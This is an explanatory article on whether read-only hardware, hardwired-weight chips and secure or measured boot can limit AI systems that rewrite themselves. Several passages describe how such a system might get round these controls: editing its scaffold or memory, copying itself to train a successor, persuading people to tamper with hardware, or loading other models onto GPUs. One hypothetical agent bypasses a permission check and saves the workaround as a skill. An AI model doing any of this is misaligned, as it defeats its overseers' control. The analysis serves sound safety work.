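# Fixed and read-only hardware as a limit on AI systems that rewrite themselves

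## What an AI system can rewrite, and what its hardware fixes

Once deployed, a large language model is mostly a set of files on a computer: a very large file of learned numbers, the code that computes with them, and further code that gives the model its instructions and tools. An AI system that can edit files can in principle edit these. Researchers call open-ended self-editing of this kind recursive self-improvement, meaning that an AI system helps to improve the mechanisms that govern its own future capabilities. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that already do limited parts of this, such as a coding agent that revises the code coordinating its own steps.

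Software cannot change some parts of a computer. The first instructions that a phone runs, for example, sit in memory that the factory wrote and no later program can overwrite. One idea for limiting self-modification is to build part of the AI system into silicon, lock it against writing, or put it on a separate machine, so that the system cannot alter that part. The write boundary is the line between what a running system can alter and what it cannot. In an ordinary deployment, this line is hard to draw because "the AI" consists of about ten components with different owners.

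### The layers of a deployed model

Gong and colleagues write the lasting state of a self-improving system as S = (B, A, θ). B is the computational substrate, meaning the hardware and the basic components that execute programs. A is whatever the system keeps for later use, such as memory, skills, tools and workflows, and θ is the model's learned parameters. Someone could freeze B and θ while A kept changing. These three parts are too coarse to show who can write to what, so the table divides them further.

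| Layer | What it is | Who or what can normally write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor circuits | The transistors and wiring of the chip | The manufacturer, before the chip ships |
| Boot ROM | The first code a chip runs, in read-only memory on the chip | The manufacturer, before the chip ships |
| Firmware | Low-level software that controls a device | The vendor, usually through signed updates; on an unprotected device, any program with enough privilege |
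| Operating system | The software that shares out the machine and enforces permissions | Administrators and the vendor's updates |
| Inference code | The programs that load the weights and do the arithmetic | The operator's engineers, and any process with write permission |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that, with the architecture, determine what the model computes | The developer, by training; later, anyone who can replace the file or write to the memory that holds it |
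| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that change behaviour while the main weights stay as they are | The operator or a customer, by further training |
| KV cache | Working memory for intermediate results on the text so far | The model's own computation, at every token |
| Prompt and stored memory | The text the model receives, and notes that persist between sessions | Users, the operator, any web page or tool whose output enters the text, and the model |
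| Scaffold | The ordinary software that supplies prompts, memory and tools and carries out the model's outputs | The operator's engineers, and the model if its tools let it edit those files |

NIST, the US standards institute, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device's memory when the power is off. Many devices never have their firmware updated, but updates are routine on graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for running large models. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, describes a boot ROM that cannot be changed and, above it, firmware that NVIDIA signs and typically bundles with releases of the driver, the operating-system component that controls the GPU.

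A running model uses the copy of its weights in the GPU's memory, so making the file on disk read-only doesn't prevent changes to that copy. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, administrators of the host machine can freely modify the GPU's memory and control registers when the GPU is in its ordinary mode. A program that has gained administrator rights could presumably do the same.

The KV cache is easy to overlook, and it can be large. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one user at 16-bit precision as

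2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes,

where the first 2 covers the two kinds of entry (keys and values) and the last is the two bytes that each number takes. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, this comes to 537 MB at about 4,000 tokens. At about 128,000 tokens, a length that Patel and Singh include only to show the scaling, it is 17.2 GB, more than the 16 GB of the weights themselves. Building the weights into a chip does not fix this layer. As Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, point out, such a chip still has to move the cache around as ordinary data.

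### Four degrees of being fixed

People call a component "fixed" under at least four different arrangements, which differ in what it would take to undo them.

In the strictest form of fixed hardware, the manufacturer sets the contents while making the chip. Mask ROM is read-only memory whose bits are set by the patterns used to make the chip, and the wiring between transistors can store information the same way. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the phone's boot ROM as immutable code laid down when the chip is fabricated. Chips with hardwired weights use this method for a whole model instead of just start-up code.

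A fuse on a chip is a microscopic link that a programming step can burn but no program can restore. A row of fuses starts out blank and can be burned to store a permanent number. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU this way, and only one security engine on the chip can read it.

Other components are writable unless a hardware signal blocks changes. Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, store their start-up firmware in rewritable flash memory. While the signal on a wire to the flash chip is on, the chip rejects any change to its protected region. Chromium's *Write protection*, from the open-source project behind ChromeOS, claims that even an attacker who had exploited the operating system and gained direct write access to all the hardware could not change that firmware.

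The loosest arrangement accepts any change that carries a valid digital signature. The vendor signs an update with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before it installs or runs the file. iPhones use a form of this called secure boot, in which each stage of startup runs the next only if Apple has signed it. The vendor can still change such a component. Under NIST's firmware guidelines, as TechTarget summarises them, the manufacturer authenticates an update and the device's owner authorises it.

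A mask ROM or a burnt fuse keeps its contents without relying on any other component, but a write-protect switch or a signature check works only as long as the component that enforces it is sound. On older Chromebooks, the switch was a physical screw. According to Chromium's *Write Protection*, newer models use a separate security chip that runs Cr50, firmware that Google writes and controls. This allows finer control over who may unlock the laptop, but it also makes the protection depend on more components. The flash chip protects the start-up firmware in response to a signal from the security chip, which runs firmware of its own. Anyone who could replace Cr50 with their own version could presumably switch the protection off.

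Signature checks have the same weakness. According to *Signed Capsule Update*, a guide to updating EDK II (an open-source code base for PC firmware), both the code that verifies an update and the database that determines which signatures count start out in flash. An attacker who can write to that flash directly can replace the verifier or add his own key instead of forging a signature. A related guide, *Asset*, therefore lists both unlocked firmware and unauthenticated updates as threats. Apple avoids this problem by putting its public key in the boot ROM, which is fixed at the factory. Even then, whoever holds the matching private key can sign new code for the later boot stages.

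### Three ways for a system to change itself

The most direct way for an AI system to rewrite itself is to change its stored code or weights. It could overwrite the weights file, run further training on itself, or edit the inference code. Gong and colleagues cite self-adapting language models, which contribute training material or edits for updating their own parameters. All of these methods need write access, so read-only storage blocks them.

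A system can also leave its model unchanged and edit the prompt, stored memory, tools or scaffold around it. The coding agent that revises its coordinating code is an example. Gong and colleagues give a hypothetical case that shows why this counts as self-change. Two coding agents meet the same obstacle and find the same workaround, which bypasses a permission check. One retains nothing. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, scores well on the task and uses the skill again in later work, when the original input may be gone. The two agents later behave differently because of the saved file, even though no weights have changed.

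An AI system might also build a successor on another machine. It might copy its weights elsewhere and train the copy, or generate data from which somebody trains a new model. In the same hypothetical case, a model trained on the second agent's workflows may inherit the shortcut. Locks on the first machine do little to prevent this. Software can copy the contents of read-only memory unless the designer has also blocked it from reading them. A system could even influence processor circuits this way, since engineers now use AI methods to generate and repair chip designs. Gong and colleagues describe how an automated repair might pass its functional tests while weakening an access control. Every later design that reuses the module would then carry the flaw.

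### Two adversaries

Whether a component counts as fixed also depends on who is trying to change it. Software running on the machine can issue any instruction its privileges allow, and a careful designer assumes it may gain every privilege. An AI system acting by itself is this kind of adversary. A person with physical access has other means, and on Chromebooks with a security chip can still disable write protection by opening the case and disconnecting the battery. The designers intended owners to have a route like this. Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection* guarantees only that nobody can remove the protection without physical access. For people who get hold of a laptop for a short time, Chromium describes a further check, which stops the machine from starting if someone has replaced the read-only firmware.

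An AI system could persuade or pay someone to open the case and tamper with the hardware for it. A guarantee that assumes the case stays closed therefore depends on locked doors and trustworthy staff.

The effect of a hardware barrier also depends on which side of it the software runs. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or change. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a region that extends over both the main processor and the GPU covers the weights, KV cache, prompts, intermediate values and output. It is meant to protect them from the host, meaning the machine's operating system and the software that runs its virtual machines. An AI system inside the region is already past the barrier, so the barrier by itself does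 not stop it from rewriting its own memory.

### A limit that no rewriting of code removes

An AI system that can rewrite every layer of its software still faces some hardware limits, such as the rate at which its chip can read memory.

To produce a token, a model makes a pass, which means running its calculation once through all its layers, and in most designs every weight takes part. The weights do not fit on the processor itself. *WaferLLM* (2025) puts the on-chip memory of a typical GPU at about 100 MB, against 10 to 100 GB of weights, so the chip has to fetch them again from separate memory for every pass. The number of passes per second therefore cannot exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. Take a model of 8 billion weights at one byte each, and NVIDIA's H100, for which NVIDIA specifies a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s:

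3,350 GB per second ÷ 8 GB per pass ≈ 419 passes per second.

If each pass yields one token, one user gets at most about 419 tokens a second. Patel and Singh apply the same bound to a range of chips and observe that adding arithmetic power does not change it.

The calculation assumes a single chip serving a single user, memory running at its advertised peak, a model that uses all its weights for every token, and no memory traffic apart from the weights. The last assumption is usually close to true. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) puts the weights at 90% to 99% of memory traffic in typical workloads. The assumption fails for long texts, because the chip must also read the KV cache at every step. With a cache the size of Llama 3 8B's, the ceiling drops to about 392 tokens a second at 4,000 tokens of text and about 133 at 128,000.

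Real systems run well below the ceiling. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models, each with 7 to 8 billion two-byte weights, on four GPUs. On the H100, they reached between 19% and 31% of the speed that the memory would allow. For Llama 3.1 8B with a short text, that is about 62 tokens a second, against a bound of about 205. Chen attributes much of the shortfall to the time the main processor spends launching each small GPU program. When he recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it, one of the models ran 1.26 times as fast on the H100, but only 1.03 times as fast on the L4, a slower GPU that was already at about 81% of its bound. An AI system that rewrote its own inference code on an H100 could therefore run perhaps three to five times as fast if it closed the whole gap, but memory speed would prevent any further gain.

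One of two ways to change this ceiling is to make the weights smaller. At four bits per weight, the same model takes 4 GB and the ceiling doubles to 838 tokens a second, but a system with fixed weights cannot make this change. The gain also depends on the code. On the L4, Chen found that one 4-bit method cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to 17, while another cut it only to 45. *LazyWeights* (2026) adds that smaller weights help only when memory traffic is the slowest part of the work; on the Nano, a small edge device, arithmetic is the slowest part, so shrinking the weights saves little time.

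The other change is to get several tokens from each pass. In speculative decoding, which Patel and Singh list as an option for fast interactive services, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, the ceiling is three times 419 tokens a second, reduced by the time spent drafting. This requires only a change of code, so a system able to edit its inference code could exceed 419 tokens a second, although with these weights on this chip it would still be limited to 419 passes a second.

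The bound is also a poor guide to total output, because a chip can serve many users in one batch, fetching each weight once and using it for all of them. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that for a 7-billion-weight model on an older GPU, the A100, memory limits a single session to about 145 tokens a second, while the arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000 across a batch. An AI system running many copies of itself would benefit in the same way. More chips can also speed up a single session if the operator splits the weights among them so that each chip reads only its share, but the chips then have to exchange results within every pass. *LIMINAL* (2025) finds that systems with current memory level off at around 750 tokens a second per user for a 405-billion-weight model. The bound doesn't apply to a chip with hardwired weights, because its weights are already in the circuits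 that use them.

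## The case for building the whole model into the chip

A GPU fetches the same billions of weights from memory for every pass, even though they never change between releases of a model. Several groups of engineers conclude that a finished model is a constant and should be built into the chip at the factory. In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li (2025) compares the result to the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s, since each chip holds one model that no software can alter.

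The engineers argue mainly from speed and energy, and some add security. These arguments need separate evidence, because a chip can produce tokens very quickly and still leave plenty for an attacker to change, and resisting every change doesn't make a chip fast.

### Why a fixed weight is cheaper to use

Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Li puts the cost of reading one bit from the memory of a laptop or phone at about 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A model with 7 billion two-byte weights occupies 14 GB, so fetching it once costs

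14 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits × 20 pJ ≈ 2.24 joules

per token, before any arithmetic. If the weights are part of the circuits that use them, this cost disappears. In Li's analytical model, one multiplication with a one-byte weight takes 201 picojoules on a GPU, of which 160 go on the memory fetch, and about 4 on a hardwired chip.

Read-only storage also takes up less room. Wright and colleagues cite a comparison in which a rewritable memory cell is more than ten times the size of a read-only one, and rewritable memory also needs extra circuits for writing. Smaller cells let the designer fit more weights on a chip and connect them with shorter wires, which saves further time and energy.

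Wright and colleagues remark that a processor with unchangeable weights made almost no sense until a few years ago, because every task needed its own model. Large language models changed this, since one model can now write code, summarise documents and answer questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, add that companies typically serve only one or a few models, so a chip that runs a single model could still do general-purpose work.

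The energy argument is weaker for a busy data centre than for a laptop. Li counts a full memory fetch for every multiplication, which is right when a GPU serves one user at a time. When a GPU serves a hundred users in a batch, they share each fetch, so it uses 1.6 picojoules per multiplication instead of 160. On Li's other figures, the hardwired chip would then use about a tenth of the GPU's energy, compared with a fiftieth for a single user. Batching doesn't speed up a single session, though, so the hardwired chip keeps its full speed advantage there.

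### Mask ROM beside the arithmetic

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, has a working chip, the HC1, which it announced in February 2026. The chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B.

Factories build a chip in layers and print each layer through a photomask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. In one common kind of mask ROM, the memory cells start out identical, and the pattern of a later layer determines which of them connect to an output wire. A connected cell reads as one binary value and an unconnected cell as the other. For a neural network, the designer places small blocks of this memory, which hold the weights, beside the multiplier circuits so that the chip can read and use many weights at once.

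Taalas describes its design only in general terms. The company claims to combine storage and computation on one chip at a density typical of DRAM, a computer's usual main memory, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The HC1 therefore does without the expensive high-bandwidth memory that sits next to a GPU. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to another, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). That fits the mask-ROM method, in which the transistors stay the same and the connections hold the weights.

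The HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 mm² of silicon, close to the largest chip that a factory can print in one piece. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. For the same model, heise online cites NVIDIA's own figure of about 230 tokens a second for its H200. It also cites independent benchmarks of 1,936 tokens a second for Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chips keep the weights in on-chip memory.

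Taalas also compressed the weights heavily, to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which would speed up a GPU too, but compression explains only part of the gap. At 3 bits per weight, the model would take up 3 GB, and an H100 could read it at most 1,117 times a second. At 6 bits, the limit would be 558. The HC1's claimed speed is 15 to 30 times these limits.

There is little independent evidence for the speed. When heise online tried Taalas's public chatbot, the chatbot reached almost 16,000 tokens a second, so the claim is roughly right on the company's own service. According to the same article, Taalas ran the benchmarks itself, and no third party had yet published measurements. Nine months later, the Russian-language report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* still attributed the 17,000 figure to Taalas.

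There is even less evidence on accuracy. According to heise online, the compression causes some loss of quality compared with a GPU running the model at higher precision, but the article gives no number. *Taalas HC1*, an article in the newsletter The Kaitchup, says the compression "clearly impacts model quality". Its writer has worked for Taalas as a contractor on evaluation and compression and so has an interest in the product, which gives the admission some weight, but the article gives no test score either. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the chip's speed comes from accepting worse answers. Anyone relying on safety tests of the original Llama 3.1 8B would also need to repeat them on the chip, because the compressed weights differ from the originals and the model may behave differently. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its second-generation chip, the HC2.

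The model is small and dates from mid-2024. A compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. At 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 chips. The Kaitchup gives a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights and would be spread across several chips.

### Weights in the wiring

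Liu and colleagues set out to hardwire a much larger model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B. The obvious method would give every weight its own multiplier. They calculate that this would take about 176,000 mm² of silicon, or more than 200 chips of the largest size. Each chip would need its own photomasks because its patterns would be different.

Their alternative exploits the fact that a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In GPT-oss 120B a neuron typically has 2,880 inputs, so a large number of them must share the same weight. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ both have the weight a, then

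ax₁ + ax₂ = a(x₁ + x₂),

and the chip can add first and multiply once. The circuit for one neuron does this in four steps:

1. The circuit has 16 regions, one for each possible weight value. A metal wire carries each input to the region for its weight, and the route of that wire is the only record of the weight anywhere on the chip.
2. The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest. At each step, the region counts how many of its wires carry a 1.
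3. Each region multiplies its total by its own constant.
4. A small adder combines the 16 results.

Suppose the inputs are 6, 2, 1 and 4, and their weights are 0.5, 3, 0.5 and 3. The wires carry 6 and 1 to the region for 0.5, and 2 and 4 to the region for 3. In binary, 6 is 110 and 1 is 001, so the first region counts a single 1 at each of the three positions and gets 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The other region gets 6 in the same way. The neuron's output is 0.5 × 7 + 3 × 6 = 21.5, the same result that four separate multiplications would give. With 2,880 inputs, this method needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

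The wires that encode the weights run in metal layers 8 to 11, near the top of the chip. Everything below them, including all the transistors, is identical on all 16 chips of the system, so the chips can share most of their photomasks. A small drawback is that the designers have to lay out the counting circuits before they know how many inputs each region will receive. They therefore give every neuron 106 counters with 32 inputs each, although 90 would be enough if the inputs divided evenly.

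Liu and colleagues compared layouts for a single matrix of weights. Their circuit, including the arithmetic, took 0.95 times the area of the ordinary on-chip memory (SRAM) needed just to store those weights. A version with one constant multiplier per weight took 14.3 times that area. This comparison is probably their most solid result because it depends on finished layouts rather than a model of a whole data centre.

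The performance figures involve more assumptions. Liu and colleagues laid out the main parts of the chip for a 5-nanometre process, and the layout passed the standard pre-manufacture checks. They then simulated 16 chips working together, but do not report having made any. The simulated system produces 249,960 tokens a second and draws 6.9 kilowatts. They measured 45 tokens a second on one H100 and so claim a 5,555-fold advantage.

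The 249,960 tokens a second is a total for many users. The model has 36 layers, and the chips process each layer in six stages, so up to 216 sequences can be in progress at once, each at a different stage. Each sequence then gets about 1,157 tokens a second. A lone user would get no more, because a token must pass through all 216 stages before the next one can start. Liu and colleagues credit Cerebras with 2,940 tokens a second, a figure they checked on its public cloud service and which is presumably the speed of a single session. If so, the hardwired system would be slower than Cerebras for one user, and its claimed 85-fold advantage compares a total for many users with the speed for one.

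The 45 tokens a second for the H100 looks much too low. GPT-oss 120B is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer contains 128 blocks of weights called experts, and each token uses only four of them. From the dimensions that Liu and colleagues give, the weights used per token come to

36 layers × 4 experts × 3 matrices × 2,880² ≈ 3.6 billion

in the experts, plus about 1 billion in the attention layers. At 4 bits each, the total of about 4.5 billion is 2.3 GB, and an H100 can read that nearly 1,500 times a second. (This leaves out the output layer, which would lower the ceiling somewhat.) Even with two bytes per weight the ceiling would be about 370. Chen's measurements of smaller models on the same GPU reached 19% to 31% of the memory bound, which here would mean roughly 280 to 460 tokens a second, and that is for one user.

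If the H100 reached its single-user ceiling, the 5,555-fold advantage would shrink to about 170-fold, or about 11-fold per chip, since the comparison is between 16 chips and one H100. Batching would probably narrow the gap further, although a larger batch also uses more of the experts, so the GPU must fetch more weights. Liu and colleagues say they tuned each system for its best throughput but give no batch size for the H100. Their claim of 1,047 times the energy efficiency uses the same H100 speed of 45 tokens a second, and would fall to about 32 times at the ceiling. Their cost comparison with a cluster of 10,000 H100s also uses that speed. A 32-fold energy saving would still be a strong reason to build the chip, if the manufactured chip achieved it.

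Liu and colleagues have an advantage over Taalas in accuracy. GPT-oss 120B comes with 4-bit weights from its developer, so hardwiring it should need little or no extra compression. Llama's loss of quality on the HC1 may therefore be specific to that pairing of model and chip, which a developer could avoid by training a model to use low-bit weights from the start.

### Multipliers made of shifts and additions

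Li takes the direct route that Liu and colleagues rejected, with a separate circuit for every weight, and tries to make each circuit very small. Take the weight w = 0.375, which is ¼ + ⅛. Dividing a binary number by four just means moving its digits two places to the right, and on a chip this needs no logic at all: the designer connects each wire two places over. So

0.375 × x = (x shifted right by 2) + (x shifted right by 3),

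which takes a single addition. Li counts 16 logic gates for it, against about 250 for a circuit that can multiply by any number. Allowing subtraction helps further, since 7 is 8 − 1 as well as 4 + 2 + 1. Li also rounds weights smaller than 1/64 to zero and removes their circuits, which in typical compressed models eliminates 15% to 25% of the weights.

Li tested the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Sixty-four hardwired multipliers needed 788 of the chip's basic logic blocks, while 64 general ones needed 1,425, or 1.81 times as many. But for a complete network with 16,384 weights, the hardwired version needed 170,502 blocks, 15 times as many as the version with stored weights and more than three times what the chip has. This is probably because a general multiplier can handle one weight after another, so a few hundred can serve the whole network,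 while a hardwired multiplier is idle whenever its one weight is not in use.

Li thinks the failure shows only that the design needs a custom chip instead of an FPGA. But the estimate for that chip also has problems. Li gives 520 mm² for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, which assumes that each weight takes up as much space as four bits of ROM. Elsewhere, Li puts each weight's circuit at 243 gates. At the usual four transistors for a simple gate, the model would need about a trillion transistors, 20 times as many as the HC1 has, and on an older manufacturing process that packs them far less densely. The 520 mm² is even slightly less than the 528 mm² that Li calculates for the stored bits alone, before any wiring. Liu and colleagues' estimate for one multiplier per weight also suggests that 520 mm² is too small. Li's paper explains how a hardwired multiplier works but doesn't establish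 that a whole language model could fit on such a chip. Li also hasn't yet tested the accuracy of a model in this form.

The design also shows that hardwiring can have little effect on overall speed. Li's chip contains no memory, so an ordinary computer, the host, does all the work that involves stored context. Li estimates that the chip finishes its work on each token in 64 microseconds, while the host needs 50 to 100 milliseconds on a laptop processor, which limits the system to 10 to 20 tokens a second. With a dedicated accelerator for the host's work, Li expects up to 188 tokens a second.

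### Computing in a fixed medium

Wright and colleagues propose using a physical material instead of digital circuits for most of the calculation. They call such a device a physical foundation model, and their worked example is a tube of glass.

Electronics would write the input numbers onto pulses of laser light and send the pulses through the tube. The glass bends light by different amounts at different points, and each region about a wavelength across acts as one parameter. As the pulses travel, these variations mix them together, much as a layer of a neural network mixes its inputs. At high intensity the glass also responds nonlinearly, which a deep network needs because without nonlinearity it would be equivalent to one large matrix multiplication. Detectors at the far end turn the light back into numbers.

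Wright and colleagues estimate that a trillion-parameter model would need a tube one millimetre square and one metre long. A pass would take about 100 nanoseconds and 100 microjoules, compared with 25 milliseconds and one joule for their GPU baseline. They describe the devices as purely hypothetical, and they call their costs for the surrounding electronics rough guesses that may be wrong by more than a factor of ten. In principle, the medium could also perform attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. The digital designs still need a KV cache for this step. They don't yet know which network architecture would suit such a medium.

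Training is a large obstacle. Developers would have to find the right pattern of glass by repeatedly simulating light moving through it, and Wright and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone could convert an existing model such as GPT-5 into a physical design. Small manufacturing variations would also make every copy compute something slightly different. Wright and colleagues suggest correcting for this with small digital networks before and after the glass, or by leaving a few of the parameters adjustable. Either remedy would allow software to change some of the learned parameters.

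### What each design leaves writable

The other layers of a deployed model still have to go somewhere, and the designs put them in different places.

| Part | Taalas HC1 | Hardwired-Neurons | Immutable Tensor | Physical foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Mostly fixed; a small share may be adjustable |
| KV cache | Writable, in on-chip memory | Writable: 320 MB on each chip, with overflow to separate memory | Writable, in the host's memory | Undecided; depends on the architecture |
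| Adapters | Writable, in on-chip memory | None yet; planned as future work | None; a proposed variant keeps some main weights writable | None as such; small correcting networks may do a similar job |
| Embeddings | Probably fixed with the rest of the model | Writable, in separate memory | Host software | Probably in the electronics around the device |
| Attention | Not clear from public accounts; the length of text is adjustable | Fixed circuits that work on writable data | Host software | Possibly in the medium |
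| Sampling | Not clear from public accounts | Fixed circuit | Host software | Probably in the electronics around the device |
| Host computer | Writable | Writable | Writable | Writable |

Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. In the Hardwired-Neurons design, the chip looks up each token's embedding in a table and passes its 2,880 numbers to the first hardwired layer. That table is stored in writable memory. A program that could write to it could swap two entries, so that the network received one word when the user had typed another. This would change the model's answers without changing its hardwired weights.

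Sampling picks the next token from the probabilities the model has calculated. Liu and colleagues build a fixed circuit for sampling and list a programmable version as future work. In Li's design the host does the sampling, so software could override the model's top-ranked token at every step.

Li's host is also involved much earlier. At each of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-weight version, the chip sends intermediate results to the host, which calculates attention and returns the result. (Li counts 832 KB of traffic per token but leaves out the queries, which the host also needs and which would add about 256 KB.) Software on the host could therefore alter the hardwired layers' inputs 32 times per token. The Hardwired-Neurons design keeps this exchange on its own chips, so it is stricter than Li's, although both fix the main weights completely.

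The designers also want to put some writable weights back. Taalas already supports adapters, and Liu and colleagues plan to add them. Li suggests a hybrid in which the matrices that feed the attention step, 30% to 40% of all weights, sit in rewritable memory so that owners can fine-tune the model. Customers want to adapt models to their own work, and a chip that can't be adapted is harder to sell. This commercial pressure could weaken hardwiring as a safeguard.

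### The security argument

Li's security argument is about theft. Anyone copying hardwired weights has to take the chip apart and image it, which costs far more than copying a file. This has no direct bearing on whether an AI system can change itself. Liu and colleagues make no security argument.

Wright and colleagues point out that fixing most of a network at manufacture leaves less room for malicious modification. They also consider an AI coding system that modifies itself. Such a system could change the mathematical operations that make up a software model, and what researchers had learned by analysing those operations might no longer hold. With fixed hardware, the analysis would still describe the device that is running.

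They also imagine learning taking place between generations of hardware. A deployed device could keep a record of surprises and lessons, which people would curate and use to train a successor. They would test the successor before manufacturing it. This would give human overseers a regular chance to inspect changes before they took effect, whereas a system that can update its own weights could make them at any time.

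The argument is sound for the main weights, because a hardwired model cannot retrain itself in place. But the checkpoint covers only changes that require new hardware. An HC1 accepts new adapters while in service, and the notes and tools in a scaffold can change from minute to minute.

Fixing the weights also stops the developer from repairing them. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their devices could be hard to correct without physical changes. Inspectors would also learn only a limited amount about one of their glass tubes by testing another, because copies would differ from the start and drift apart as heat or radiation damaged them. Digital chips are designed so that working copies give the same results, so the security argument suits the HC1 better than the analog devices for which Wright and colleagues proposed it. They are applied physicists who describe themselves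 as far from expert in AI safety, and they present the argument tentatively.

The HC1's speed can work against the safety case, because fixing what the weights contain does not limit how much work the system does with them. The Kaitchup suggests using the speed to let a model reason at greater length, or to generate many answers and keep the best. On the figures above, the HC1 produces tokens about 74 times as fast as an H200, so the same frozen weights could solve harder problems within a deadline.

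### AMD's purchase of Taalas

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas. The deal closed on 17 November, according to the German investors' report *AMD-Aktie* (2026). AMD has not published a price, but *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* puts it at up to $2.9 billion, including $1.4 billion in conditional payments.

AMD says it will integrate the technology into its future accelerators and build systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs, but it has named no products or dates. It cites performance and efficiency in running trained models as its reasons, and presents the technology as a complement to the rest of its range. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had said in July that she expected GPUs to remain the majority of the AI chip market because they can run newly developed models, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*.

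The purchase is good evidence that a major manufacturer takes the speed and energy argument seriously, but it gives little support to the security argument. In the kind of system AMD describes, the hardwired chip would work alongside GPUs that run whatever weights someone loads onto them. An AI system that gained control of such a machine would not need to alter the hardwired model, because it could load a different model onto the GPUs and send its work there. To prevent that, some other part of the machine would have to control which models and programs may run.

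## The case for a small fixed root that checks everything else

The part of a machine that controls which models and programs may run can be very small. On this view, a manufacturer has to make only a few kilobytes of start-up code and a few dozen bytes of key data unchangeable, because that code can block altered versions of anything else from running, or at least report the alteration. The model stays in an ordinary file, so its developer can still repair it, which would be impossible if its weights were hardwired.

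Hashing lets a small fixed root check much larger files. A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short digest, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest, so 32 fixed bytes can identify a terabyte of weights. A chip that stores only the digest of its maker's public key can check any number of files that the maker signs later.

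### Secure boot, stage by stage

Engineers call the fixed part the root of trust, since every later check relies on it and nothing on the machine checks it. With secure boot, a typical start-up goes like this:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs the boot ROM, because its circuits give it no other starting point.
2. The boot ROM copies the next program, the bootloader, from flash memory, together with a public key and a signature. It hashes the key and compares the result with a digest that the manufacturer burned into the chip's fuses. If the two differ, the key belongs to someone else and the start-up stops.
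3. The boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on the bootloader.
4. It compares the bootloader's version number with a counter in the fuses and refuses any version below the counter.
5. The bootloader runs, and checks the operating system in the same way before starting it.

Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, rely on this arrangement for small devices that run AI models.

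If a program alters the operating system on disk, the bootloader rejects the altered system at the next start. The program would have to alter the bootloader to get past this check, but the boot ROM would then reject the bootloader. Disabling a check always requires altering an earlier stage, and the earliest stage, the boot ROM, is fixed in silicon.

The counter blocks the reinstallation of old versions. Suppose version 6 has a security flaw and version 7 repairs it. Version 6 still has a valid signature, so an attacker could put it back and use the flaw. Burning another fuse after the update raises the counter, and nobody can lower it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists counters of this kind among the components that controls on AI chips would need. If version 7 of an AI model turns out to behave worse than version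 6, however, the operator cannot go back once the counter is raised. An operator would probably want to try a new model for a while before raising it.

If a server refuses to start when its firmware fails a check, an AI system with write access could disable the server by corrupting that firmware. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) therefore recommends recovery as well as protection against unauthorised changes and detection of any that occur. OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for roots of trust, adopts the same three aims. According to *Signed Recovery*, another of the EDK II firmware guides, the code that checks a recovery image starts out in flash, like the code that checks updates, so the root has to protect it as well.

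A whole machine may need more than one root. TechTarget gives the example of a hard disk whose controller runs its own firmware on its own small processor, and which may need a separate chain of checks. The same applies to the GPUs in an AI server, because each starts from its own boot ROM. The server then has several small roots, often from different companies.

### Measured boot and attestation

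Measured boot keeps a record of what started, whether or not anything blocked it. Before each stage runs the next, it hashes the next stage's code. The digest is called a measurement. The hardware combines the measurement with the contents of a special register:

new register = hash(old register, measurement)

The register starts at a known value when the power comes on. Software can add a measurement but cannot write a value of its choice. If an attacker has replaced the bootloader, the boot ROM measures the replacement before running it, so the register already includes its digest before the false code can do anything. To hide this, the code would have to find a further measurement that returned the register to the expected value, which would mean breaking the hash function. The order of the stages also affects the final value, because each result goes into the next calculation.

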